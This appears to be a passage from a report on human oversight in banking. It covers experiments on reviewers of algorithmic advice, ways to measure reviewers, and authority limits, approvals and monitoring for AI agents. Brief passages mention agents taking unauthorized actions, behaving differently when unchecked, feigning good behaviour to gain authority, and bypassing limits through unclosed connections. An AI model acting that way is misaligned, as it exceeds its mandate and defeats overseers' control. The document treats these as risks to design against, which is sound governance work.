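With a 4 percent error rate, the bank should keep the reviewer on payments and take her off loan refusals. But the loan figures include only the bank's own losses. If a wrongly refused applicant also loses $3,000, perhaps by borrowing elsewhere at a higher interest rate, each corrected error saves $3,500 and the break-even error rate falls from 40 percent to about 9 percent. A bank that leaves out its customers' losses will therefore undervalue the review of refusals.

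### Laypeople with an algorithm's advice

Few institutions know their reviewers' values of *c* and *f*, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. Two early ones recruited laypeople through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In the first, *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 people read short profiles of criminal defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. Some also saw an algorithm's estimate. The defendants were real people whom courts had released, so the researchers knew the actual outcomes.

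A false positive in this experiment is a defendant who was rated as likely to break the terms of release but didn't. The false positive rate was 17.7 percent for people working alone, 14.8 percent for people who saw the algorithm's estimate, and 10.1 percent for the algorithm by itself. Seeing the estimates improved people's judgment, but the estimates became less accurate when people changed them. Only 23.7 percent of those who saw the estimates scored better than the algorithm on the cases they judged. More confident participants tended to be less accurate.

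Participants also raised the algorithm's estimate more often for Black defendants (30 percent) than for white defendants (22 percent). Green and Chen link these increases to features such as prior arrests, which were more common among the Black defendants and which the algorithm had already counted. A reviewer can therefore introduce a racial disparity by counting the same fact twice, even if she never considers race.

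The second experiment, which Green and Chen describe in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), is closer to banking. It had 1,156 people predict bail outcomes and another 732 predict whether borrowers from the online lender Lending Club would default. Each prediction earned a score:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. If a borrower repays, someone who predicted a 20 percent chance of default scores 0.96, and someone who predicted an 80 percent chance scores 0.36.

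| Loan predictions | Average score |
|---|---|
| People alone | 0.757 |
| People who see the algorithm's estimate | 0.802 |
| People who predict first, then see the estimate and may revise | 0.813 |
| People who see the estimate and learn the outcome after each case | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.823 |

Having people make their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's estimate worked best in both settings. Filling in the estimate as the default answer did no better than just showing it, and neither did explaining it. Learning the outcomes made people less accurate. A loan is either repaid or not, and after seeing the first result many participants moved their predictions toward 0 or 100 percent.

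A good reviewer relies on a system more when it is right than when it is wrong. The experiment tested five ways of using the algorithm in two settings, loans and bail. People relied on the algorithm more when it was right in only one of the ten combinations, loans with explanations. In three of the five bail conditions, they relied on it less when it was more accurate.

These results are a warning about human review, but the participants didn't work the way loan officers do. They were laypeople, and for loans they saw the same seven facts as the algorithm, such as income and credit score. They couldn't find errors by gathering more information, as a loan officer can by calling an employer or asking for a missing bank statement.

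Professionals can also resist advice on a large scale. Green and Chen cite research on Kentucky, which in 2011 required judges to use risk assessments when deciding on pretrial release. The tool recommended immediate release without a money bond for 90 percent of defendants. The actual rate rose only slightly, to 35 percent, and then fell back toward its old level. Some of the judges' refusals may have been right, so the gap between the two rates does not measure how many errors they made.

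### Bankers and recruiters with a biased system

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from banking and half from human resources. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the test.

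The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. For the lending task, each applicant received the equivalent of €4.30, which an imaginary project tripled, and then chose how much to give back to the lender. For the hiring task, applicants added up numbers for five minutes. The researchers trained two kinds of AI on the results. The "generic" AI considered gender and nationality and favored men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" AI left both out.

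Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. One group had no AI, one had the fair AI and one had the generic AI. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

The warning didn't change how much the reviewers relied on the AI, and they were as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one. Working alone, they favored women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the biased AI they discriminated against women. The biased AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. In every group, people's choices reflected their previously stated preferences to about the same degree. Human review therefore didn't remove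 the system's bias, and reviewers remained biased even when the system was fair.

Even so, the professionals didn't follow the AI very often. When it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. That fairly describes how often they followed the AI, but the biased AI still changed who got the loans and jobs. Frequent disagreement with an AI is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are filtering out its bias.

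The benefit of following the AI may be overstated, because the researchers had no separate set of applicants on which to test it. The professionals also saw the same facts as the AI, apart from gender and nationality, which the fair AI ignored. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants thought they were better than AI at judging an applicant's particular situation, which the experiment gave them little chance to do. HIIG, a German research institute that studies the internet and society, similarly argues from a case study of lending that ambiguous cases require human judgment.

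### Reviewers with something to check

People did much better in a study of court cases. A court can issue a default judgment when a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, but only if the case meets certain requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compares people who checked these requirements alone with people who used an AI tool called the Default Assistant.

People alone were less accurate than the tool on every requirement, but with the tool they matched or beat its accuracy on most. They caught most of its wrong recommendations. The study defines over-reliance as cases where people with the tool followed a wrong recommendation and people without it got the answer right. These losses were smaller than the gains from accepting correct recommendations.

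The court study's result probably differs from those of the loan and bail studies because the task is different. A reviewer can check the case papers to see whether a requirement is met, but no document shows whether a borrower will repay. Banks do both kinds of work. Checking that an AI system copied an applicant's income correctly is like the task in the court study, while deciding whether a 30 percent risk of default should be 20 percent is like the task in Green and Chen's. Reviewers will probably help a bank more by checking the facts behind a score than by adjusting the score by instinct.

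All the people in the lending and bail experiments were new to the system. Each made 12, 25 or 40 judgments, which a loan officer might make in a day or two. After a year, she may trust the system far more or far less, and a bank that tests its reviewers only during training won't detect that change. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) treats this as a question of experimental design, and classifies trials partly by whether they tried to measure how an algorithm's effect changes with repeated use.

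### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who ran the laypeople experiments with Chen, later applied the evidence to policy. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and objects that they assume people can oversee algorithms but don't test whether they can.

He argues that reviewers miss errors, and also that the promise of review can lead institutions to adopt flawed models and let them blame the reviewers. Suppose a bank considers a scoring model that wrongly refuses many applicants with little credit history. The risk committee would reject the model if it made decisions alone, but accepts it once the bank promises that a clerk will approve every refusal. The clerk has two minutes for each case and sees only the score, so she corrects almost no errors. When an applicant complains, the bank replies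 that an employee made the decision, and the clerk takes the blame for errors she had no realistic chance of catching.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court made the same assumption in *State v. Loomis*, a case that Green and Chen discuss. It required a notice about the limitations of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and told courts to use discretion with its scores. Discretion helps only if a judge can tell which scores are wrong, and the participants in Green and Chen's experiments generally couldn't.

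Green proposes a two-stage process for governments. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm. A private bank has no obvious equivalent to this public review, but it could apply the first stage without a change in the law.

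In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) observes that keeping a person in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector policy, and doubts that it preserves accountability. Green's evidence supports putting the burden of proof on the institution that wants to rely on its reviewers. It doesn't support the broader claim that people can't oversee algorithms, since the reviewers in the court study caught most of the tool's mistakes.

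### What review is for besides accuracy

One reply is that review has purposes other than reducing the error rate. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, links human oversight to preventing discrimination and to fairness, in the form of accountability and empathy. A bank customer who appeals a wrong refusal needs someone who can listen to her and correct it. That person is valuable even if routine checks by other staff don't improve the bank's overall accuracy.

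This is a good reason to keep appeals and named decision-makers, but a weaker reason to have a person approve every decision. The clerk in the example is accountable on paper, yet she can't explain the refusal or change it. Accountability requires the bank either to give her the file and enough time, or to hold the manager who designed the process responsible.

The other reply is that the quality of oversight can be tested. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine opinion piece written while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, begins with Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car hit and killed in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. No one can take over a car in that time, so a simple test would have shown that the alert offered no protection. A loan reviewer usually has time to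 act, so a test of oversight in lending has to measure whether she uses that time well.

Testing answers much of Green's objection, and he asks for it himself in the first stage of his proposal. So both sides can agree that a bank shouldn't count a reviewer as a safeguard until it has measured how well she catches errors.

### Four ways to measure a reviewer

#### Override rate

How often a reviewer changes the system's output is the easiest measure and one of the most misleading. The table compares the reviewer from the first example with a much better one, both checking the same 10,000 decisions.

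| | First reviewer | Better reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed | 120 | 300 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 192 | 12 |
| Override rate | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Wrong decisions left | 472 | 112 |

An override rate of zero over thousands of cases is a reason to investigate, especially if the system is known to make mistakes. If reviewers do override the system, the bank needs to know which overrides were right. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the full Joint Research Centre report (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., 2025), recommends that reviewers be able to justify their overrides and have access to data on their own performance and biases. These recommendations came from the interviews and workshops, and the experiment didn't test them.

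Performance data could make reviewers less accurate if the bank designs it badly. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, people who learned the result of each case became less accurate. A monthly summary might work better, because a single default is weak evidence of whether the decision was reasonable. The summary could read, "Of the 40 applicants you approved against the system's advice, 12 have missed payments."

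#### Planted test cases

A bank can measure *c* and *f* directly by adding cases with known answers to a reviewer's queue. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows how to build such cases. It uses 19 tasks in which an assistant recommends a restaurant that should meet several criteria. In the faulty version of each task, the restaurant fails exactly one criterion, and the overseer can always see a customer review that reveals the problem. An overseer who misses the error therefore had the information needed to catch it. The overseers in the study are language models, so although the method could be used to test people, the results don't show how well people would do.

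To test a loan officer, the bank might plant a refusal based on an income of $2,800 a month when the attached payslip shows $8,200. The bank also has to plant correct decisions, or she could get a perfect score by overturning everything. If she catches 15 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate is 30 percent, give or take about 13 percentage points. Wrong overrides are rarer, so the bank needs more correct cases to measure them. If she overturns 10 of 500 correct decisions, the rate is 2 percent, give or take about 1 point.

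This is the only one of the four measures that gives the bank both numbers in the break-even formula. However, reviewers may learn to recognize the planted cases, and the bank can plant only the kinds of errors it has thought of. The bank must also make sure that no planted refusal reaches a real customer.

#### Time per case

The length of time a file is open can show that it wasn't properly reviewed, since nobody can read 40 pages in ten seconds. But a file left open for ten minutes may not have been reviewed either, because the reviewer may have been away from their desk.

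The evidence that haste harms review is mostly expert opinion. In a Financial Times article that the Ford School (2025) quotes, Green says that overseers have tight schedules and many cases. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, predicts that people will face thousands of authorization requests from AI agents and start approving them by reflex. Both claims are plausible, but neither establishes a minimum review time. A bank could set one by timing reviewers on cases with planted errors and finding the time below which they miss more of them.

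#### A judgment recorded first

The bank can ask a reviewer to write down her own judgment before she sees the system's. It can then calculate how far the system moved her, using a formula from Green and Chen:

influence = (final judgment − first judgment) ÷ (system's estimate − first judgment)

If an officer first puts the risk of default at 30 percent, sees the system's estimate of 60 percent and settles on 50, the influence is 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67. A value of 0 means she ignored the system, and 1 means she adopted its answer. An officer who scores close to 1 on every case probably adds little. Comparing values across groups of customers can also reveal bias. In the first bail experiment, when the algorithm's estimate was higher than participants' own, its influence averaged 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones.

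Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the algorithm's estimate helps measure review, and it also has the best experimental support as a way to improve it. It produced the highest scores in both of Green and Chen's settings. In the bail setting, it also reduced the racial gap in the algorithm's influence by 81.5 percent compared with showing the estimate immediately. But accuracy improved only slightly, people still did worse than the algorithm alone, and they couldn't judge how accurate the algorithm was.

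It also takes longer, since the reviewer considers each case twice. A bank could require it for a random 5 percent of cases and still learn how much the system influences each officer. But the bank shouldn't assume that an officer's first judgments show how she would decide if she never used the system. In the loan experiment, people's first predictions scored 0.799, compared with 0.757 for people who never saw the algorithm, apparently because they had learned from the algorithm's earlier estimates. To measure the system's full effect, the bank would have to compare officers who use it with officers who don't.

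### What review costs

Human review is expensive, which gives a bank a reason to cut it whether or not it works. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times column by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding on the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75 percent of those costs, and the AI model's processing made up 20 to 25 percent. The figures are second-hand and describe only one kind of agent. The executive suggests that banks collect evidence of where review catches serious problems and where it only adds delay, though he accepts that some checks may be necessary for audit even if they rarely change anything.

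Each fixed error costs more as the system improves. In the first example, if each review takes three minutes and the reviewer's time costs $40 an hour, checking 10,000 decisions costs $20,000, or about $167 for each of the 120 errors she fixes. If the system's error rate falls from 4 percent to 0.4 percent, she fixes only 12 errors for the same $20,000, or about $1,667 each, and still overturns about 199 correct decisions.

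Software can choose which decisions people review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of internal agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. At that ratio, human review depends almost entirely on whether the software picks the right 50. A bank that reviews only flagged decisions has the same weakness on a smaller scale, so its reviewers should also check a random sample of unflagged decisions.

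## Who sets a class, how it is enforced and when it changes

A bank may decide that its AI refund agent can pay claims of up to $100 without human approval. The decision takes effect only once an authorized manager signs it and engineers build the limit into the payment system. The bank also has to keep the limit up to date, because the agent's model, its tools and the fraud it faces can all change later.

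### Who proposes a class and who signs it off

Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk among three "lines of defense": the business unit that takes the risk, the risk and compliance staff who challenge it, and the internal auditors who check both. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues apply this division to the authority of AI agents, and the table adapts it to the refund agent.

| Who | What they do |
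|---|---|
| Disputes department | Proposes the $100 limit, runs the agent and answers for what happens to customers |
| Risk and compliance staff | Set the policy on agents' authority and challenge the department's error figures |
| Internal audit | Checks whether the right person approved the limit and whether the system enforced it |
| Board and senior management | Decide how much risk the bank accepts and approve the policy |

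Under this scheme, the business unit makes the final decision on an agent's authority and only consults the risk, compliance and legal teams. This is a weakness because the head of disputes saves money when the agent needs fewer approvals, so she has a reason to propose a higher class, which she can then approve herself. This may be acceptable for $100 refunds, but for payments the bank can't recover, it would be safer to require the risk team's consent as well.

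Zheng and colleagues propose that an agent should have no more autonomy than the organization is prepared to answer for. If no senior manager will sign off on an agent sending large payments on its own, the agent should keep asking for approval.

### The Senior Managers Regime

UK financial regulation makes named people answer for their part of a firm. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a firm assigns each key area of its business to a senior manager, whom the FCA must approve. Each manager has a Statement of Responsibilities that lists what she answers for, and she must take "reasonable steps" to prevent regulatory breaches in her area. An AI system can't take her place, because it has no legal personality and no one can sue or prosecute it.

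Mills finds that the regime works well at the first three levels of his spectrum, where people still make the decisions. At L3, a manager may need to show that her staff effectively challenge the AI's recommendations. At L4, overseeing the process becomes harder. The regime is under the most strain at L5, where a firm may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control over a system that acts continuously.

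No firm told the Review that this model of accountability should change, but firms wanted to know what would count as reasonable steps. Mills recommends that the FCA clarify this and track how quickly firms move toward L4 and L5. He also sees personal accountability as a check on firms that might otherwise treat fines as a cost of growth.

The Review gives mixed assessments of how serious the problem is. One table describes accountability as clear even at L5, though harder to exercise, while the text warns that the regulator may be unable to identify who was responsible in practice. These can both be right. Suppose the refund agent's provider updates its model, and within two days the agent has paid 300 fraudulent claims. The regulator can easily identify the manager responsible for disputes, but will find it harder to decide whether she could have prevented the loss. She will have a stronger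 defence if she had arranged to hear about updates in advance, capped the daily total of refunds and set an alert for unusual claims.

A written authority class would help her because it records what she approved and on what evidence, but it would help much less if the bank never enforced it.

### From a written limit to a blocked action

In 2026, several AI developers reported that agents they were running or testing had taken actions they weren't authorized to take. An agent can misread or ignore a written instruction, so a bank needs to enforce important limits in systems that the agent can't change.

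de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call their design for this bounded decision authority. It uses the policy filter and authority filter described earlier to sort everything an agent could do. In symbols:

*D′* = *C*(*D*)

*EDS* = *A*(*D′*)

*D* is the set of all actions the agent could take, and *D′* is the subset that the policy filter *C* permits. *EDS*, the "effective decision space," is the part of *D′* that the authority filter *A* lets the agent carry out now without asking. The agent refers the other actions in *D′* to a person. Actions outside *D′* are forbidden, even if a person approves them.

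The table applies these rules to an agent that pays the bakery's suppliers.

| Action the agent could take | Permitted at all? | Allowed alone now? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $900 to the usual flour supplier | Yes | Yes | The agent pays |
| Pay $12,000 to a new supplier | Yes | No | An employee decides |
| Pay $900 to the usual supplier, whose account number changed this morning | Yes | No | An employee decides |
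| Raise its own payment limit | No | No | The system blocks it |

The agent could have made the $900 payment alone yesterday. Its class is the same today, but the new account number has raised the risk, and the authority filter accounts for that risk.

One piece of software decides which class an action belongs to, and another enforces that class's limits at a point the action has to pass through, such as the payment system. This works only if every important action passes through such a point. If the agent can also reach the payment system through an old connection that someone forgot to close, it can bypass the limits.

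Permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A bank may allow one agent to update suppliers' account details and another to pay existing suppliers. If the first accepts a fraudster's account number and the second pays it, each has stayed within its permissions. The bank therefore has to check what its agents can do in sequence. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues would also watch for agents that repeatedly come close to a limit, which can be an early sign of trouble.

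The design is a proposal and has not been tested to see whether it reduces violations. The proposed evaluation would compare similar operations with and without the design, and deliberately introduce faults to see whether the design contains them. The comparison would also measure drawbacks, including delays to customers and extra work for staff.

One simulation tested a related idea, reducing agents' authority when overall results become unfair. It used 200 credit models to assess two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. With only local checks, the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. When the system downgraded some of the models and applied corrections, the gap stayed at about 5.2 points. But the simulated control could measure the gap directly. A real bank would have to estimate it from incomplete data, and would already have refused some loans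 by the time it noticed the gap.

### An approval tied to one action

An employee who approves a payment relies on the facts in front of her. If those facts change before the money leaves, the bank may have an approval for a payment she would now refuse. Kurz and colleagues propose a rule to prevent this. An approval counts only if it is still current and she gave it for this exact action, under the same mandate, policy, system configuration and state of facts. In symbols:

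*H* = valid(*z*, *t*) ∧ bind(*z*, *a*, *m*, *p*, *γ*, *s*)

Here *z* is the approval, *t* is the time, and *a* is the action, including the amount and the person affected. The mandate is *m*, the policy is *p*, and the state of the facts is *s*. The configuration, *γ*, covers the model, its tools and its prompts. The symbol ∧ means "and," so if either part is false, *H* is false and the payment can't go ahead.

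For example, the bakery is preparing to pay its flour supplier $12,000. At 10:00 an employee sees an invoice and a record showing that all the flour arrived, and approves the payment. At 10:20 the bakery reports that it has sent back half the flour because it was wet. At 11:00 the system is due to commit the payment, so it compares the approval with the current facts.

| | When the employee approved | At 11:00 | Same? |
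|---|---|---|---|
| Action | $12,000 to the flour supplier | $12,000 to the flour supplier | Yes |
| Mandate | Pay the bakery's suppliers | Pay the bakery's suppliers | Yes |
| Policy | Version 3 | Version 3 | Yes |
| Configuration | That morning's model, tools and prompts | Unchanged | Yes |
| Facts | All the flour arrived | Half went back | No |

The last row makes *H* false, so the system holds the payment. A system that checked only for approval would have sent $12,000, although the bakery may now owe about half that. If the employee decides $6,000 is right, paying that amount is a different action and needs its own approval.

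Kurz and colleagues require a named role to take charge of each held payment, with deadlines for reviewing it and updating the customer. If the reviewer misses her deadline, the case moves to someone else, but the payment stays on hold.

#### The other conditions

Human approval is one of nine conditions that the payment must meet at the moment of commitment:

*I* ∧ *S* ∧ *P* ∧ *Z* ∧ *C* ∧ *H* ∧ ¬*R* ∧ *K* ∧ *W*

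The system must confirm, in order, that the right people and machines are involved, that the action is within their delegated powers and follows policy, that the evidence supports it, and that the configuration matches the mandate. The human control must be in place, and the authority must not have been revoked. Finally, the bank must be able to cover the possible losses and record the decision.

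For a system that acts while a person watches, *H* works differently. The supervisor must be available, have enough information and have the power to stop the payment. She must also have enough time:

time to detect + notify + assess + stop ≤ time until the payment commits

If these steps take 5, 10, 60 and 5 seconds, she needs 80 seconds. A payment that commits 60 seconds after the problem appears will go through before she can stop it, so the bank has to delay the payment, require approval, or admit that its supervisor can only review what has already happened. Comparing the time she needs with the time she has is a better test of supervision than asking whether someone has a dashboard.

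#### What the rule leaves open

Kurz and colleagues require a new approval after a "material" change in evidence or authority, and the main practical difficulty is deciding which changes are material. If a bank counts every new email about an invoice, its employees will approve the same payment several times and may stop reading carefully. A bank that counts too little will send payments based on outdated facts. The proposal makes one sensible exception for when other payments use up part of a shared limit. The approval remains valid, and the system checks the limit separately.

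Software can also enforce the wrong rule perfectly. A manager might authorize an agent to act alone only on verified invoices, and an engineer might leave out the word "verified" when configuring the software. Kurz and colleagues simulated an omission of this kind in 576 cases. The software followed the rule it had received in every case but broke the original rule in 192, so testing whether it obeyed its settings would not have revealed the error. Auditors therefore need to compare the settings with the document the manager signed.

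The rule about approvals is also a proposal, although its designers have tested a program that implements the full set of conditions. The correct answer was to block the release in 123 of 144 simulated histories. A version that relied on facts from an earlier stage let 23 of those 123 through, while two versions that checked current facts let none through. The same team wrote the rules, the cases and the expected answers, so the result shows that the program does what its designers intended. The tests involved no real payments and did not measure how well employees review cases or how reliable language models are.

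### Singapore's guidelines and framework

Singapore has produced official expectations for how firms govern AI and a more technical framework for agents. Its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued its final AI risk guidelines on October 7, 2026, after a consultation that began in November 2025. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, firms should meet the first set of expectations from October 7, 2027, and the rest by October 7, 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* describes the first set as covering oversight and risk management systems, and the second as controls over an AI system's life cycle.

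The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, including agents. Boards and senior managers must oversee AI risks, with clear accountability. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that each firm needs an inventory of its AI systems that includes their approved modes of use and the people accountable for them. When assessing a system's risk, a firm must also consider how much autonomy it has given the system. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting require stricter controls, while basic policies are enough for low-stakes uses such as proofreading emails.

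A bank could record its authority classes in this inventory, because "approved mode of use" is close to what a class describes. The entry would appear next to the name of the person responsible for it. But an inventory only lists what a system is supposed to do. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents.

The more technical work is Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a white paper that MAS published with financial institutions and technology firms on July 3, 2026. According to Fintech News Singapore, it is aimed at agents that take actions such as initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications. Charltons Quantum explains that firms need real-time checks because agents increasingly work too fast for people to intervene.

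SAFR places checkpoints between an agent's proposal of an action and its execution. They cover how the firm authorizes the action, when a person must review it, and what is recorded. For the bakery's $12,000 payment, a checkpoint could confirm that the agent may propose it, send it to an employee because the payee is new, and record her decision and reasons. The bank can then use the record to investigate and put things right if the payment turns out to be wrong.

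SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is not regulatory guidance, a supervisory expectation or an indication of future rules. A bank can therefore follow the guidelines without adopting SAFR. But if the bank lists an agent in its inventory as one that "acts with approval," it will need checkpoints of some kind to make sure that the agent does.

### Raising a class

A bank may want to give more authority to an agent that works well. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues argue that an agent should never gain authority automatically, however well it has performed. They list conditions for an upgrade, and the table applies them to a proposal to let the refund agent pay claims of up to $500 on its own. The details in the second column are invented.

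| Condition | What the bank might require |
|---|---|
| Evidence of good performance | Results from claims between $100 and $500, including those that employees corrected |
| Stress tests | Forged receipts, coordinated false claims and misleading messages |
| Independent validation, if the stakes are material | A team outside the disputes department repeats the tests |
| Stable conditions | No major change planned in the model, the refund policy or the types of claim |
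| Rollback | A tested way to restore the $100 limit within minutes |
| Time limit | The new limit expires after six months unless the bank renews it |
| Formal approval | A named manager signs the change and the reasons for it |

When the time limit expires, the agent returns to the lower limit unless a manager has looked at recent results and decided to continue. Otherwise the agent would keep its authority until someone objected, and by then the people who understood the original evidence may have left.

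Independent validation matters because an institution has an incentive to find that its own governance works, as de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work for a bank, acknowledge. For studies of their design, they recommend publishing the hypotheses in advance and giving outside academics the right to publish whatever they find. A bank is unlikely to do this for every refund limit, but it could for its most consequential agents.

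Rollback depends on people as well as software. If the agent handles 400 of the larger claims a day and each would take an employee three minutes, restoring the old limit requires 20 hours of work a day, or two and a half full-time reviewers. A bank that has moved those employees elsewhere can't really restore the limit, and those who remain may be out of practice. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues argue that a credit analyst who hasn't exercised judgment for years can't meaningfully review a credit agent. They propose that the bank measure its reviewers' skill before it automates the work, then require regular practice and recertification.

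### Lowering a class

Lowering a class should be much easier than raising one. A person should approve every increase, but software can lower a class immediately if the bank has agreed on the conditions in advance. The table gives example responses to four events.

| Event | Immediate response | What restores the old class |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains a new tool | It may not use the tool alone | Tests of what it can do with the tool and its existing permissions |
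| The provider updates the model | The agent asks for approval again | Repeating the original tests on the new version |
| The agent's decisions drift from their usual pattern | Staff check a larger sample, then lower the limit if they can't explain the change | An explanation, and a correction if something is wrong |
| The agent causes serious harm or breaks a limit | The bank suspends the affected actions | An investigation, a fix and a new approval |

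Kurz and colleagues' conditions could enforce the first two rows. The mandate specifies the model, tools and prompts, so a change to any of them makes the configuration condition fail until the bank updates the mandate. This works only if the bank can detect the change. Under Singapore's guidelines, a firm remains accountable for AI that someone else supplies, and should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service if it can't bring the risk within acceptable limits.

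Drift is harder to detect because it may begin before anything goes visibly wrong. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose comparing the agent's current mix of decisions with the expected one:

*M* = 1 − (*J* ÷ ln 2)

*J* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. *M* is 1 when the two mixes are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose the refund agent is expected to pay 70 percent of claims, send 20 percent to an employee and request more evidence for 10 percent. One week it pays 50 percent, sends 40 percent to an employee and still requests more evidence for 10 percent. The share it sends to employees has doubled, but *M* falls only to about 0.96. A bank therefore has to base its alarm level on how much *M* normally varied in past data rather than on intuition.

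In a simulation, this measure gave a median warning of 65 time steps before the agent broke a limit, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. The simulated agents always changed their harmless decisions first, which gave the measure an advantage. A real agent might go straight to the harmful action. It might also start paying the wrong claims while still paying 70 percent of all claims, in which case *M* wouldn't change.

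False alarms also cause harm. A holiday can change the mix of claims without making the agent less reliable, and if the bank responds by requiring approval for everything, customers wait longer. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues therefore recommend responding in stages, first monitoring the agent more closely, then reducing its authority, then isolating it, and finally shutting it down. A bank should skip the early stages when the agent can make payments that nobody can recover.

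Many banks may not be ready to change an agent's authority this quickly. When the MongoDB executive who wrote about human oversight in The Business Times suggested changing an agent's mandate in real time, a senior figure at one global bank called it a difficult question that needed more analysis. Setting triggers in advance partly addresses the problem, because people can take their time deciding when an agent's authority should change, and software can then apply the change as fast as the agent acts.

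### Whether a good record justifies more authority

A good record is relevant evidence, but it is easy to overestimate. When an employee approves each refund, the results reflect her work as well as the agent's. If the agent proposes 5,000 refunds and employees correct 95 mistakes but miss 5, the bank's recorded error rate is 0.1 percent, while the agent's own error rate is 2 percent. Had the agent acted alone, 20 times as many errors would have gone through. The bank should therefore judge the agent by its original proposals.

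More authority can also expose an agent to different cases. Thousands of good decisions on claims below $100 are weak evidence of how it will handle $500 claims, which may involve more complicated disputes. Fraudsters may also take more interest in an agent once it can pay them $500 without approval. On Zheng and colleagues' scale, the typical failure at higher levels is a badly chosen goal or limit. Carrying out approved steps correctly therefore doesn't show that an agent's instructions are good enough for it to work without approval.

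The agent may also behave differently when no one is checking. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues cite research suggesting that behavior learned in training may not persist under the incentives of deployment. Yet they present the prospect of more authority as an incentive for agents to comply. These ideas are in tension, because good behavior aimed at gaining authority is weaker evidence of what an agent will do once it has that authority.

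A shadow trial would provide better evidence. The agent could decide claims between $100 and $500, but the bank would not carry out its decisions. Employees would decide the same claims without seeing the agent's answers. The bank would then investigate the disagreements and a sample of the agreements, since the agent and the employee might both be wrong. This would test the agent on the kind of claims it would receive, without anyone correcting it first.

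A shadow trial can't show how fraudsters will respond when real money is available. To learn that, the bank needs a small live trial with a low daily total, close supervision and an expiry date. If the agent does well, the bank has evidence only for that limit and those claims, and it would need new evidence before letting the same agent pay $5,000.
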